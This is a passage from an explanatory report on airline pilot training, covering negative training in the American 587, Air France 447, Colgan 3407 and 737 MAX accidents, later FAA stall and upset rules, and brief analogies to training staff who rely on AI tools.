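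Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) was not compulsory for every airline, though the FAA later proposed requiring it for all of them. LOFT also needs a steady supply of new scenarios, as the NRC's examinations do, so that crews don't already know them.

### Training built from the job

The other reform changed how airlines decided what to teach. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005), the agency had first dealt with simulator hardware, at the industry's urging. In August 1987 its administrator met airlines' chief pilots and executives in Kansas City to discuss crew performance and other matters. A joint task force that followed recommended a special regulation in June 1988 to permit new kinds of training.

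The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990) created a voluntary alternative to the standard rules. An airline that joined began by analysing what its crews had to do. It could then propose what, how, when and where to train and test them, but the FAA had to approve each programme. The airline also collected data on crew performance to justify its departures from the standard rules. Crews had to demonstrate proficiency instead of completing a set number of hours.

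The programme also assessed pilots as a crew. Scenario designers combined technical tasks with skills such as communication, so a crew might have to handle a failed system while dividing up the work and agreeing on a plan. In 2005 the FAA moved the programme into its permanent airline rules, with support from airlines and the main pilots' union.

An airline in the programme had good reason to drop exercises that its pilots always passed and spend the time on weaker skills. But the data could only cover events that somebody had thought to test. If no scenario included a false airspeed reading, the airline could not tell from good results how crews would handle one.

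### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 took off from New York and flew into the turbulent wake of an airliner ahead. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times. The tail fin broke off under about twice the maximum in-service load assumed in the certification rules. The crash killed all 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

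The first officer had taken American Airlines' Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course in recovering from *upsets*, such as an extreme bank. The airline created it in 1996, after a review found that loss of control was the leading cause of accidents to large airliners. Before then, pilots of these aircraft generally had no upset training.

Pilots normally roll an aeroplane with the control wheel, which moves panels on the wings. The rudder can also roll it, but indirectly, by swinging the nose so that the aeroplane sideslips and then rolls. A pilot who sees no roll at first may push harder or reverse the pedals, and the delayed roll can then be violent. The January 1997 course booklet taught that the rudder becomes the most effective roll control when the wing meets the air at a steep angle.

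American did warn pilots to use the rudder gently. In a 1997 course video, the instructor recommended applying a little rudder smoothly and said that jamming on full rudder was how to enter a spin. But in May 1997, one of American's managers called it "exceptionally dangerous" to teach rudder as the main way to control roll in these recoveries. That August, the manufacturers and the FAA jointly praised the course as "excellent" but objected to its "excessive emphasis" on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach "rudder first" or "rudder only".

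The simulator exercise was more misleading than the classroom teaching. The instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet. After light turbulence, the aeroplane rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure the roll went that far, the airline had programmed the simulator to ignore the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

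No input could stop the roll in the exercise, so a pilot might learn to hold the controls at their limits and wait. A real aeroplane would respond to the controls at once. The exercise also exaggerated the danger, since pilots of large airliners who had reported wake encounters usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none estimated more than 60. The pedals also moved too far in American's simulator. At 240 knots, the real A300-600 limits pedal travel to 7.9 degrees, but investigators who pushed the simulator's pedals fully got between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

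Designers of an exercise for staff who rely on AI tools could make a similar mistake. If they kept an error hidden by making the tool ignore a sensible follow-up question, staff might learn that asking such questions is pointless.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the first officer's unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder, and named the design of the rudder system and parts of the training as contributing factors. It also concluded that the exercise might have given pilots negative training in how to respond to wake turbulence.

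The caution is justified, because nobody can know how this pilot would have flown without the course. A captain who flew with him in 1997 remembered him responding to a minor wake encounter with rapid, alternating full rudder, and insisting afterwards that the course had taught him to do this. That is direct evidence of a link, though it rests on a memory several years old. The captain had never seen another pilot react that way, which suggests that the course reinforced a personal tendency more than it created one.

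Investigators later had six pilots repeat the exercise in the simulator. The first time, four said the onset surprised them, and five used the wheel and rudder almost together. They then flew it five more times, starting only when they said they were ready. On the last run, when they could choose their own method, most waited at least a second after moving the wheel before using the rudder. Practice, as well as forewarning, may explain the change, but a pilot's response to an expected upset doesn't reliably show how they would first react to an unexpected one.

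The NTSB asked the FAA for guidance to help airlines avoid negative training, according to Claims Journal (2004). American stopped mentioning a heavy jet in the exercise. The instructor now put the aeroplane into an upset, froze the simulator and discussed the situation before the pilot took over. These changes removed the false lesson about wake turbulence, but they also meant that the upset no longer surprised the pilot.

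## Air France 447: what the pilots had practised and what they met

All three pilots of Air France Flight 447 had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator within the previous 15 months. On 1 June 2009, at night over the Atlantic, they met a real one, probably because ice crystals blocked the probes that measured the speed of their Airbus A330. Less than five minutes later the aeroplane hit the sea, and all 228 people aboard died.

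Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, and in May 2011 they raised both flight recorders from the seabed. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, compares the recordings with the pilots' training records and with earlier failures of the same kind.

### Four and a half minutes

The A330 has three separate systems for measuring speed. Each uses a *Pitot probe*, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Heaters normally keep the probes clear, but in some high clouds ice crystals enter faster than the heaters can melt them. The displayed speed then drops until the ice clears, usually within a minute or two.

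At about 02:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying and also standing in for the captain. He had 807 hours on this aircraft type, while his colleague, who was monitoring, had 4,479.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the *autothrust*, which sets engine power, disconnected soon after. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The sudden drop made the flight-control computers switch from *normal law*, which prevents the pilot from stalling the aeroplane, to *alternate law*, which lacks that protection.

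A gust rolled the aeroplane to the right. The pilot flying corrected the roll with large sideways movements of his stick, but he also pulled back, and within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. When the BEA later simulated the next 50 seconds or so without his inputs, the aeroplane gradually rolled, but its pitch and height changed little.

When a probe on this model freezes at 35,000 feet, the displayed altitude also drops by about 300 feet, and the displayed vertical speed briefly changes. The pilot may have believed those readings and pulled up to regain the height he seemed to have lost.

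At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He read out some of the warning messages in no clear order, then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, though not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for 29 seconds, but by 02:10:36 it was correct again and showed that the aeroplane had lost about 50 knots.

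The stall warning, a voice repeating "stall", had sounded twice in the first few seconds. It returned at 02:10:51, when the aeroplane was at about 37,500 feet. The pilot flying applied full power and pulled the nose up again. The aeroplane reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain came back at about 02:11:42, around the time the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The aeroplane was then falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and the air was meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees. None of the three pilots diagnosed the stall. The recordings end at 02:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

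### What the pilots had rehearsed

Air France added an exercise on false airspeed to its 2008–09 simulator programme after rainwater got into the speed probes of some A320s, a smaller model than Flight 447's aircraft. The pilot flying had done the exercise on 2 February 2009, four months before the accident. By coincidence, the simulated flight took off from Rio de Janeiro, as Flight 447 did.

In the exercise, all three systems gave the same wrong speed, so the aeroplane produced no warnings. The crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and engine power, perform an emergency manoeuvre from memory, and then use a table to find the right pitch and power for each phase of flight. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise caused little or no surprise and that they expected to perform the manoeuvre.

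| | In the simulator | On Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Shortly after take-off, then other phases below 10,000 feet | 35,000 feet |
| Speed readings | All three wrong in the same way | Fell and recovered at different times |
| Warnings | None | An autopilot alarm, a series of messages and a stall warning |
| Flight controls | Normal law | Alternate law |
| Expectation | Pilots knew which failure to expect | No notice |
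| Stall practice | First signs only, at low altitude, in a separate course years earlier | A full stall from about 38,000 feet |

Air France and Airbus had a sensible reason for placing the failure near the ground. An airline cannot practise it in every phase of flight, and both companies considered take-off the most critical. Airbus's course also began the failure just after take-off.

But the exercise taught pilots to look for a subtle mismatch, and the real failure produced more messages than the central warning display could show at once. The display had room for only seven lines, so the crew had to clear the first messages before they could see the rest. The messages the monitoring pilot read out concerned the effects of the failure, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. According to the BEA's specialists in human behaviour, pilots can perform a memorised manoeuvre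 reliably only if they have rehearsed it until the problem itself triggers it. Air France's pilots had learned to connect the manoeuvre with different signs from those the crew met.

The instructions were also unclear. Air France told crews to perform the manoeuvre only if the false speed dangerously affected the flight. In late 2008 the airline asked Airbus about the procedure. Airbus replied that the memorised actions were for situations that compromised safety, and that it did not consider cruise to be one of them. A crew who skipped the manoeuvre would turn to Air France's written procedure, which did not remind them to switch off the automatic systems.

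Air France's rules required the captain to call for an emergency manoeuvre by name. While the captain rested, that duty presumably fell to the co-pilot standing in for him, who was already busy flying. The regulations did not require specific teamwork training for two co-pilots left in charge together.

### Stall training

The co-pilots had covered stalls when they qualified on the A320, in 1998 and 2004. Air France did not train them on stalls again when they moved to the A330 or in recurrent training. The A320 course demonstrated the first signs of a stall at low altitude. Pilots learned to apply full power while reducing the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, and to expect to lose little height. On Flight 447 the pilot flying applied full power but raised the nose, which increased the angle of attack.

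The captain had more relevant experience. He had done a simulator exercise on stalling at 33,000 feet while qualifying on an older Airbus, the A300, at another airline. But the aeroplane had already stalled by the time he returned to the cockpit.

Crews had also received mixed messages about whether to believe a stall warning. Air France's briefing for the airspeed exercise listed the warning as something that could help them. But a 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude readings. In November 2008 Air France told its A330 and A340 pilots about six recent airspeed failures and noted that the crews had felt no approach to a stall even though the warning had sounded. The notice did not repeat the airspeed procedure.

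At cruising height, turbulence alone can trigger a genuine stall warning, because at Mach 0.8 in alternate law the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the point where the warning sounds.

Pilots' fear of flying too fast may have made a stall harder to recognise. Their theory courses taught dangers of high speed that modern aircraft generally no longer present. At a conference for airlines in December 2008, Airbus warned that pilots could confuse a low-speed stall with *high-speed buffet*, a shaking caused by flying too fast. It did not mention that its own computer-controlled aircraft are free of high-speed buffet. If the pilot flying mistook the shaking for high-speed buffet, keeping the nose up would have made sense to him. The power levers were at idle by 02:12:02, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

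### A safeguard that crews did not use

Certification rules sort failures into four levels of severity (minor, major, critical and catastrophic) and require more severe failures to be less likely. Airbus rated a sudden drop in several speed readings as "major", partly because crews would be trained in the procedure for it.

Ten airlines reported 16 such incidents in cruise on A330s and the similar A340s between February 2005 and March 2009, 12 of them after the start of 2008. Each time, Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed and kept the "major" rating. Under that rating, Airbus did not have to notify the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which was responsible for the aircraft's continuing safety.

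Until September 2008, EASA knew of only one earlier cruise incident, from 2003. That month the French authorities forwarded a letter from the head of another airline, Air Caraïbes, and EASA asked Airbus for a review. In March 2009 EASA also kept the "major" rating, although nobody could explain the increase in incidents, and left airlines to decide whether to replace the probes. When rating failures, EASA assumed that crews had basic flying skills and enough training to apply the procedures. It did not consider the exercises each airline actually used.

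Air France's crews reported nine incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. The airline's safety staff interviewed most of the pilots and checked recorded flight data for any loss of control. In autumn 2008 Air France concluded that the incidents did not immediately affect safety. It kept pressing Airbus for a technical solution, and in April 2009 it decided to replace the probes. The first batch of new probes arrived six days before the accident, but none had been fitted to the aeroplane that crashed.

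After the accident, the BEA studied 13 earlier incidents for which it had crew reports and flight data. The autopilot had disconnected in all of them. The investigators found no sign that any crew had carried out the memorised actions or the rest of the procedure. The crews had not switched off the flight directors (the guidance bars on their displays) or tried to set the recommended pitch of 5 degrees. Four crews had not identified the situation as unreliable airspeed.

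A comparison of 17 incidents, including two of the 13, helped explain why. Some crews found it hard to choose a procedure among so many warnings. Others were sure the readings were wrong, so they did not think the "unreliable airspeed" procedure applied.

All 13 aeroplanes stayed within their safe limits. The pilots held a normal cruising attitude or descended, and the airspeed readings returned. These safe outcomes made the missing safeguard easy to overlook. Air France had checked for loss of control, and Airbus had checked whether the systems worked as designed. Neither check would have shown that crews were coping without the procedure that the safety rating partly relied on.

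The BEA could study only incidents with enough data, so the 13 cases were not a random sample. Even so, none of the 13 crews followed the procedure, which would be very unlikely if crews normally did. A company that relies on staff review to catch AI errors similarly assumes that staff check the AI's work if it never measures how often they do.

### Pilots, cockpit or training

The case for pilot error is strong. The BEA listed six events as causes. The first was the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five concerned the crew, who destabilised the flight path, did not connect the loss of speed readings with the appropriate procedure, corrected the climb late and too little, did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall. Using a simulation, the BEA attributed the climb mainly to the pilot's inputs. Investigators could not establish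 how much the crew had slept in Rio, but the cockpit recording contained no objective sign of fatigue.

The BEA's human-factors group also asked whether another crew would have responded the same way. Judging by the 13 earlier incidents, another crew probably would not have used the procedure either. But it probably would not have kept pulling the nose up, since five of the earlier crews deliberately descended after a stall warning.

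But other crews had responded similarly. In 2003, at least two probes froze on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled up. The nose reached 13 degrees up, but they pushed it down sharply when the stall warning sounded. In 1974, frozen probes misled a Northwest Airlines crew in the United States, who mistook a stall warning for high-speed buffet and tried to slow down. Their Boeing 727 stalled and crashed. The NTSB then recommended that pilots learn to rely on pitch when speed readings are unreliable.

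The design of the stall warning made the situation harder for the crew to understand. The warning worked only with valid angle-of-attack readings, and the system treated these as invalid when all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Engineers chose this rule mainly to prevent false alarms, but it meant the warning could stop while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose at about 02:12:17, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. Lowering the nose was the right action, but the returning alarm could have discouraged him from continuing.

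Ice had also interfered with the warning earlier. The two bursts in the first seconds each lasted less than a second. The second burst should have continued for about two seconds longer, but the false speed readings had probably raised the angle at which the warning sounded.

The *flight director* was another possible source of confusion. Its bars show the pilot where to point the aeroplane to follow a selected path. They disappeared when the speeds became unreliable and reappeared whenever two speed readings agreed again. For ten seconds from 02:10:26 the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 02:10:47 to 02:11:40, through most of the long stall warning, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody knows whether the pilot was following them. The airspeed procedure required the crew to switch off the flight directors, which would have removed this guidance.

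The design explains only part of the accident. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped, and the flight path was going wrong before the bars guided the pilot towards a steep climb. The crew may have heard the warning without taking it in. The BEA cited experiments in which people under heavy workload relied on what they could see and ignored an alarm that conflicted with it. The pilots also had no direct display of the angle of attack to check the warning against.

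Training best explains why crews at several airlines failed to use the procedure. It explains the prolonged climb less well, because four of the 13 earlier incidents involved Air France crews who kept control. Better stall training might still have saved Flight 447, because the aeroplane was flying normally enough to recover when the stall warning returned at 02:10:51. Nobody can test that, but this was the main point at which the missing practice could have helped.

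Although the crew had made mistakes, the BEA also recommended changes to the cockpit and to training. It made 41 safety recommendations to aviation authorities, including on cockpit design, pilot training and flight simulators. Its specialists considered that if the instruments do not let pilots identify a failure quickly, specific training has to make up for it.

### Better simulators and less warning

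Simulators still lacked flight-test data for a full stall. They could reproduce the first shaking before a stall but not the much stronger shaking that can follow. The exercises gave pilots no guidance on how to recover. Simulators also did not alert the instructor when the simulated aeroplane went beyond the conditions in which the data were valid.

The BEA made recommendations on both the simulators and the exercises. It also reported the early thinking of an international working group, led by the Royal Aeronautical Society, that was already studying how to improve them. The group wanted more realistic simulators, to reduce the risk of negative training, and exercises that produced startle and surprise, so that pilots could learn to work under stress.

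These two aims can conflict. An instructor who surprises a crew with a full stall in an inaccurate simulator may teach them a false lesson that the surprise makes memorable. American Airlines' wake-turbulence exercise had similarly combined surprise with unrealistic controls.

Surprise is also hard to maintain in simulator training. Managers at Airbus and Air France told the BEA that trainees soon learn what a scenario contains and prepare for it. Regulators later changed the training rules, and researchers tested whether unpredictable exercises work better than predictable ones.

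### The criminal case

The BEA does not assign blame, so legal responsibility was a matter for the French courts. Prosecutors accused Air France of failing to train its pilots for frozen speed probes despite the known risk, according to AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. They accused Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines urgently about the probes or to ensure suitable training for crews. Both companies denied criminal liability.

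In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found that the companies had been imprudent in some respects, but that no indisputable causal link connected their errors to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but then appealed against the acquittal.

On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. She said the companies could have avoided the accident if each had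 fully grasped how serious the probe failures were.

Lawyers for the families argued that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude, and the training records largely support this. The crew had practised false airspeed, but only at low altitude and without the warnings they later faced. It is harder to establish whether different practice would have prevented the crash, and the two courts disagreed about how certain the link between training and the crash had to be or how to trace it.

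Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Airbus and Air France both announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial is possible if the court finds fault with the verdict (*Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*).

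## Airline training rules after 2009 and the 737 MAX

A stall accident less than four months before Air France 447 did more to change American training. On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York, and the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off. The captain needed to lower the nose, but he pulled back and the wing stalled. The *stick pusher* then pushed the column forward to reduce the angle of attack, and he pulled against that too. The aeroplane crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach*.

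At the time, airline crews practised only the approach to a stall. They knew it was coming and had to recover while losing as little height as possible. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* on the crash concluded that this training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall and had not covered recovery from a full one. But training was only part of the explanation. The captain's reaction was inconsistent even with the training he had received, and the NTSB thought it looked like startle and confusion. Both pilots had missed the falling speed on their displays, and fatigue had probably impaired them. The captain also had long-standing weaknesses in basic flying that nobody had adequately addressed.

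Colgan's winter course may have added some negative training. It included a NASA icing video that could lead pilots to expect a tail stall, which calls for pulling back on the control column. The NTSB found no evidence that the Q400 was susceptible to tail stalls, and thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately attempting a tail-stall recovery.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require pilots to practice fully developed, unexpected stalls in which the autopilot disconnects. It also asked for pilots to experience the stick pusher in a simulator, and for standards on how accurately simulators reproduce a full stall.

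### The new exercises

The FAA had already proposed new training rules in January 2009, a month before the Colgan crash. In August 2010 Congress directed it to finish them, in a law that also made stall and upset training compulsory for airline pilots. The FAA published the final rules in 2013 as *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*. Airlines had until 12 March 2019, about ten years after the crash, to introduce the new exercises the rules required.

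Section 121.423 of the aviation regulations groups the exercises as *extended envelope training*. An aeroplane's envelope is the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. The current text, *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training*, requires a level C or D simulator unless the FAA approves a temporary alternative.

| Exercise | What the pilot practises | Repeated at least every |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | Manoeuvring by hand just above the stall speed | 24 months |
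| Loss of reliable airspeed | Flying by hand, mainly by pitch and engine power | 24 months |
| Departure and arrival | Flying by hand, on instruments, what the autopilot usually flies | 24 months |
| Upset recovery | Returning to normal flight from an extreme attitude | 24 months |
| Full stall | Recovering after the wing has stalled, and letting any stick pusher do its work | 24 months |
| Bounced landing | Recovering when the aeroplane bounces on the runway | 36 months |

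The airspeed exercise is the closest to what happened on Air France 447. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), describes the failure spreading to other systems that depend on airspeed, so that pilots practise with varying amounts of automation. That would be more realistic than Air France's old exercise, which produced no warnings. But the regulation does not specify the height at which the failure should occur, so an airline could meet its wording with another exercise just after take-off.

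### A full stall, step by step

The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015) describes a sample session. The instructor first explains that an airliner may stall quite differently from the light aircraft the pilot learned in. In the simulator, with plenty of height, the instructor makes the speed fall, for example by reducing engine power. The pilot may call out the warnings as they appear but does not act on them. With the instructor's encouragement, the pilot keeps increasing the angle of attack until the wing stalls. The shaking grows stronger, and the aeroplane becomes less stable and may roll.

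The pilot then recovers in a set order:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and autothrust.
2. Lower the nose until the stall warnings stop.
3. Level the wings.
4. Adjust the engine power as needed.
5. Retract the speed brakes.
6. Return gently to the intended flight path.

Engine power comes fourth in the FAA's stall recovery procedure because, at low speed, full power from engines mounted under the wings can push the nose up. The FAA sets no limit on how much altitude the pilot may lose. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had learned to apply full power and to expect little loss of altitude. The FAA warns that some pilots will have to unlearn earlier procedures.

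Pilots need repeated practice with the stick pusher. Most instructors told the FAA that pilots usually resist it the first time, typically by pulling back, regardless of their classroom training. The FAA therefore wants pilots to repeat the exercise until they let the pusher lower the nose. These are instructors' impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the Colgan captain's reaction was common. They also support Bainbridge's view that classroom teaching without exercises is not enough.

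Full-stall practice carries its own risk of negative training, because the pilot has to fly through warnings that should prompt an immediate recovery on a real flight. The FAA tells instructors to discuss this danger.

Computers normally prevent a stall on aircraft such as the A330, so the instructor switches the simulator to a mode without that protection and clears the related warnings before the exercise starts. Pilots can then concentrate on handling the aeroplane, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to recognise their stall while still working through the warnings.

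### Surprise in training but not in checks

Examiners grade only the recovery from an impending stall, at the first warning, and not from a full stall. The FAA says examiners should not use surprise, but instructors may use it in training, where they normally don't tell pilots that a stall scenario is coming. In one sample scenario, the aeroplane is near its maximum altitude with the autopilot on. The instructor distracts the crew, perhaps with a minor malfunction or a call from air traffic control, and lets the speed fall.

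The NTSB had asked for training in unexpected full stalls. Under the FAA's guidance, pilots instead practise an expected full stall and an unexpected approach to a stall. A practical reason to separate them is that a pilot who reacts correctly to an unexpected warning never reaches the full stall, so the instructor can guarantee one only by asking the pilot to delay recovery. But pilots trained this way may never practise recognising a full stall that they did not help to create, as the crew of Air France 447 needed to do.

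The FAA also keeps upset recovery out of graded checks. Pilots continue training until they meet the standard, and instructors should surprise them without trying to trap them or destroy their confidence.

### Preventing an upset

The FAA's definition of an upset includes an unintended pitch of more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, a bank of more than 45 degrees, or a speed unsuitable for the conditions. The new training prioritises noticing that the aeroplane is leaving its intended path and correcting it early, whereas earlier courses mostly taught recovery from a fully developed upset.

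Much of this depends on the monitoring pilot, who is not flying and is often in a better position to notice a problem. That pilot should first point it out, then suggest a correction and, if necessary, take the controls. On Air France 447, the monitoring pilot's repeated requests to descend did not prevent the crash.

The FAA also recommends practising in darkness and cloud. An aviation safety group studied 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of the aeroplane's attitude or energy. In 17 of them, the pilots had no outside view. The FAA warns against rapid, full reversals of the controls, like those that broke the tail off American Airlines Flight 587.

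A simulator cannot reproduce the sustained forces that a pilot feels in a real recovery. Pilots who move the controls the right amount in the simulator may therefore move them too little in an aeroplane, where the same movement feels much more violent. Instructors have to explain this difference, and the FAA requires them to learn the limits of the simulator they use.

In 2012 the FAA and EASA, the American and European aviation regulators, combined their efforts on loss of control at meetings hosted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards. EASA later introduced upset-training requirements for European airlines.

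### Modelling the stall

Many existing simulators could not support these exercises. Their stall tests had mostly checked the speed at which a stall began, not how the aeroplane behaved afterwards. Engineers can extend a model fairly safely from limited measurements at lower angles of attack, but they need many more test points to check it around a full stall, where the aeroplane may become unstable.

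The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) amended Part 60 to require that simulators used for full-stall training model angles of attack at least 10 degrees beyond the stall. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected that a pilot who recovered properly would reduce the angle immediately. The NTSB pointed out that Colgan's aeroplane had gone 13 degrees beyond the stall. The FAA kept the 10-degree requirement but noted that the Colgan aeroplane reached its highest angle only after the captain repeatedly made the wrong inputs over about 30 seconds.

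The requirement suits training in prompt recovery, but it offers less assurance about a long fall like that of Air France 447, in which the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees. The FAA also dropped a proposal to test older simulators against measurements of stalls in cruise and in turns, because the data might not exist. A pilot with suitable experience judges those simulated stalls instead, so the evidence is weaker for cruise, the phase of flight in which Air France 447 stalled.

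Instructor stations for upset training also now had to provide information on the simulator's expected accuracy, the aeroplane's limits and the pilot's control inputs. After the Air France 447 crash, the BEA had noted the lack of a warning about simulator accuracy.

The amendment took effect on 31 May 2016. Existing simulators that airlines wanted to use for the new exercises had to meet its requirements by 12 March 2019. The FAA estimated that modifying them would cost $72.7 million and expected the owners to recover the money by renting out simulator time. Before the deadline, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA had advised airlines they could start early, although many simulators still lacked the data for full stalls and upsets.

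### Evidence-based training

The American rule is still a list of manoeuvres. *Evidence-based training*, set out in ICAO's manual Doc 9995, uses data on accidents and routine flights to identify what crews most need to practise. Crews then fly realistic scenarios, and instructors grade them on competencies such as communication, decision-making and flying by hand, instead of on a fixed list of manoeuvres. This approach is optional for European airlines. The nearest American equivalent, the Advanced Qualification Program, is also voluntary.

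Grading pilots on competencies could make checks less predictable but still fair. An airline can give two pilots different malfunctions and still compare how well they worked through them, provided its instructors grade consistently.

The FAA similarly advises airlines to build stall and upset exercises from accidents, incidents, recorded flight data and pilots' reports. But these sources mostly cover problems crews have already met. An airline has little or no such history for a new system, so it depends on the manufacturer to explain how the system can fail.

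### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was high. Boeing addressed this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the *stabilizer*, the horizontal surface on the tail.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either angle-of-attack sensor was enough to start it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Boeing's manual for pilots did not explain the system before the first accident.

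On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker went off as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the movements stopped until they retracted them. Over the next six minutes the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements, the last few only partly. The aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

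A different crew had the same fault on the aeroplane's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with the *cutout switches*, which disconnect it from the stabilizer. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and landed safely.

In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave the electric trim off.

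Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. After two nose-down movements, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder showed two brief electric trim movements, which suggests someone had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS acted again, and the aeroplane dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard.

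### What Boeing had tested

While designing the aeroplane, Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping, but they did not have to deal with a stick shaker or with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

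Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that crews would readily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" to trim against it. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a *runaway stabilizer*, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing rated the hazard "major", the same rating Airbus gave to frozen speed probes, and both ratings depended partly on crews responding as the manufacturer expected. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to act at lower speeds too, it repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the rating.

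The crews of the three flights responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The alerts added to their workload and made it harder to choose a procedure. The pattern of movement may also have misled them. Boeing expected crews to recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and then started again.

The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA on 26 September 2019. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an announcement that Boeing and the FAA had wrongly predicted how the crews would respond. The NTSB did not base its recommendations on any analysis of whether the pilots had acted correctly.

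The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also recommended that manufacturers of other airliners do the same and that the FAA tell foreign regulators about the problem. It wanted the FAA to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them. A joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. The NTSB's last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts appear together, and then to require that such systems be installed.

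### Would training have helped?

Before the Lion Air crash, airlines had little chance of designing an exercise for this failure, because an instructor can insert only a malfunction that somebody has identified, disclosed and programmed into the simulator. Boeing had identified unwanted MCAS movement as a hazard, but it had not examined the alerts that a false sensor reading would produce at the same time or explained MCAS to pilots. Airlines could have had crews practise an ordinary runaway stabilizer, but that exercise would probably have involved steady movement without the other warnings.

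The new American exercises would have covered only part of what the 737 MAX crews faced. They include conflicting airspeed readings but do not specifically require practice with a stabilizer that keeps moving. The accidents also do not show whether those exercises work, because the American rule did not apply to Lion Air or Ethiopian Airlines and became compulsory only two days after the second crash.

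Companies that buy AI tools depend on their suppliers in a similar way. If a supplier adds a step that automatically rewrites a tool's answers without telling its customers, the customers' trainers will not know to prepare staff for mistakes in that step.

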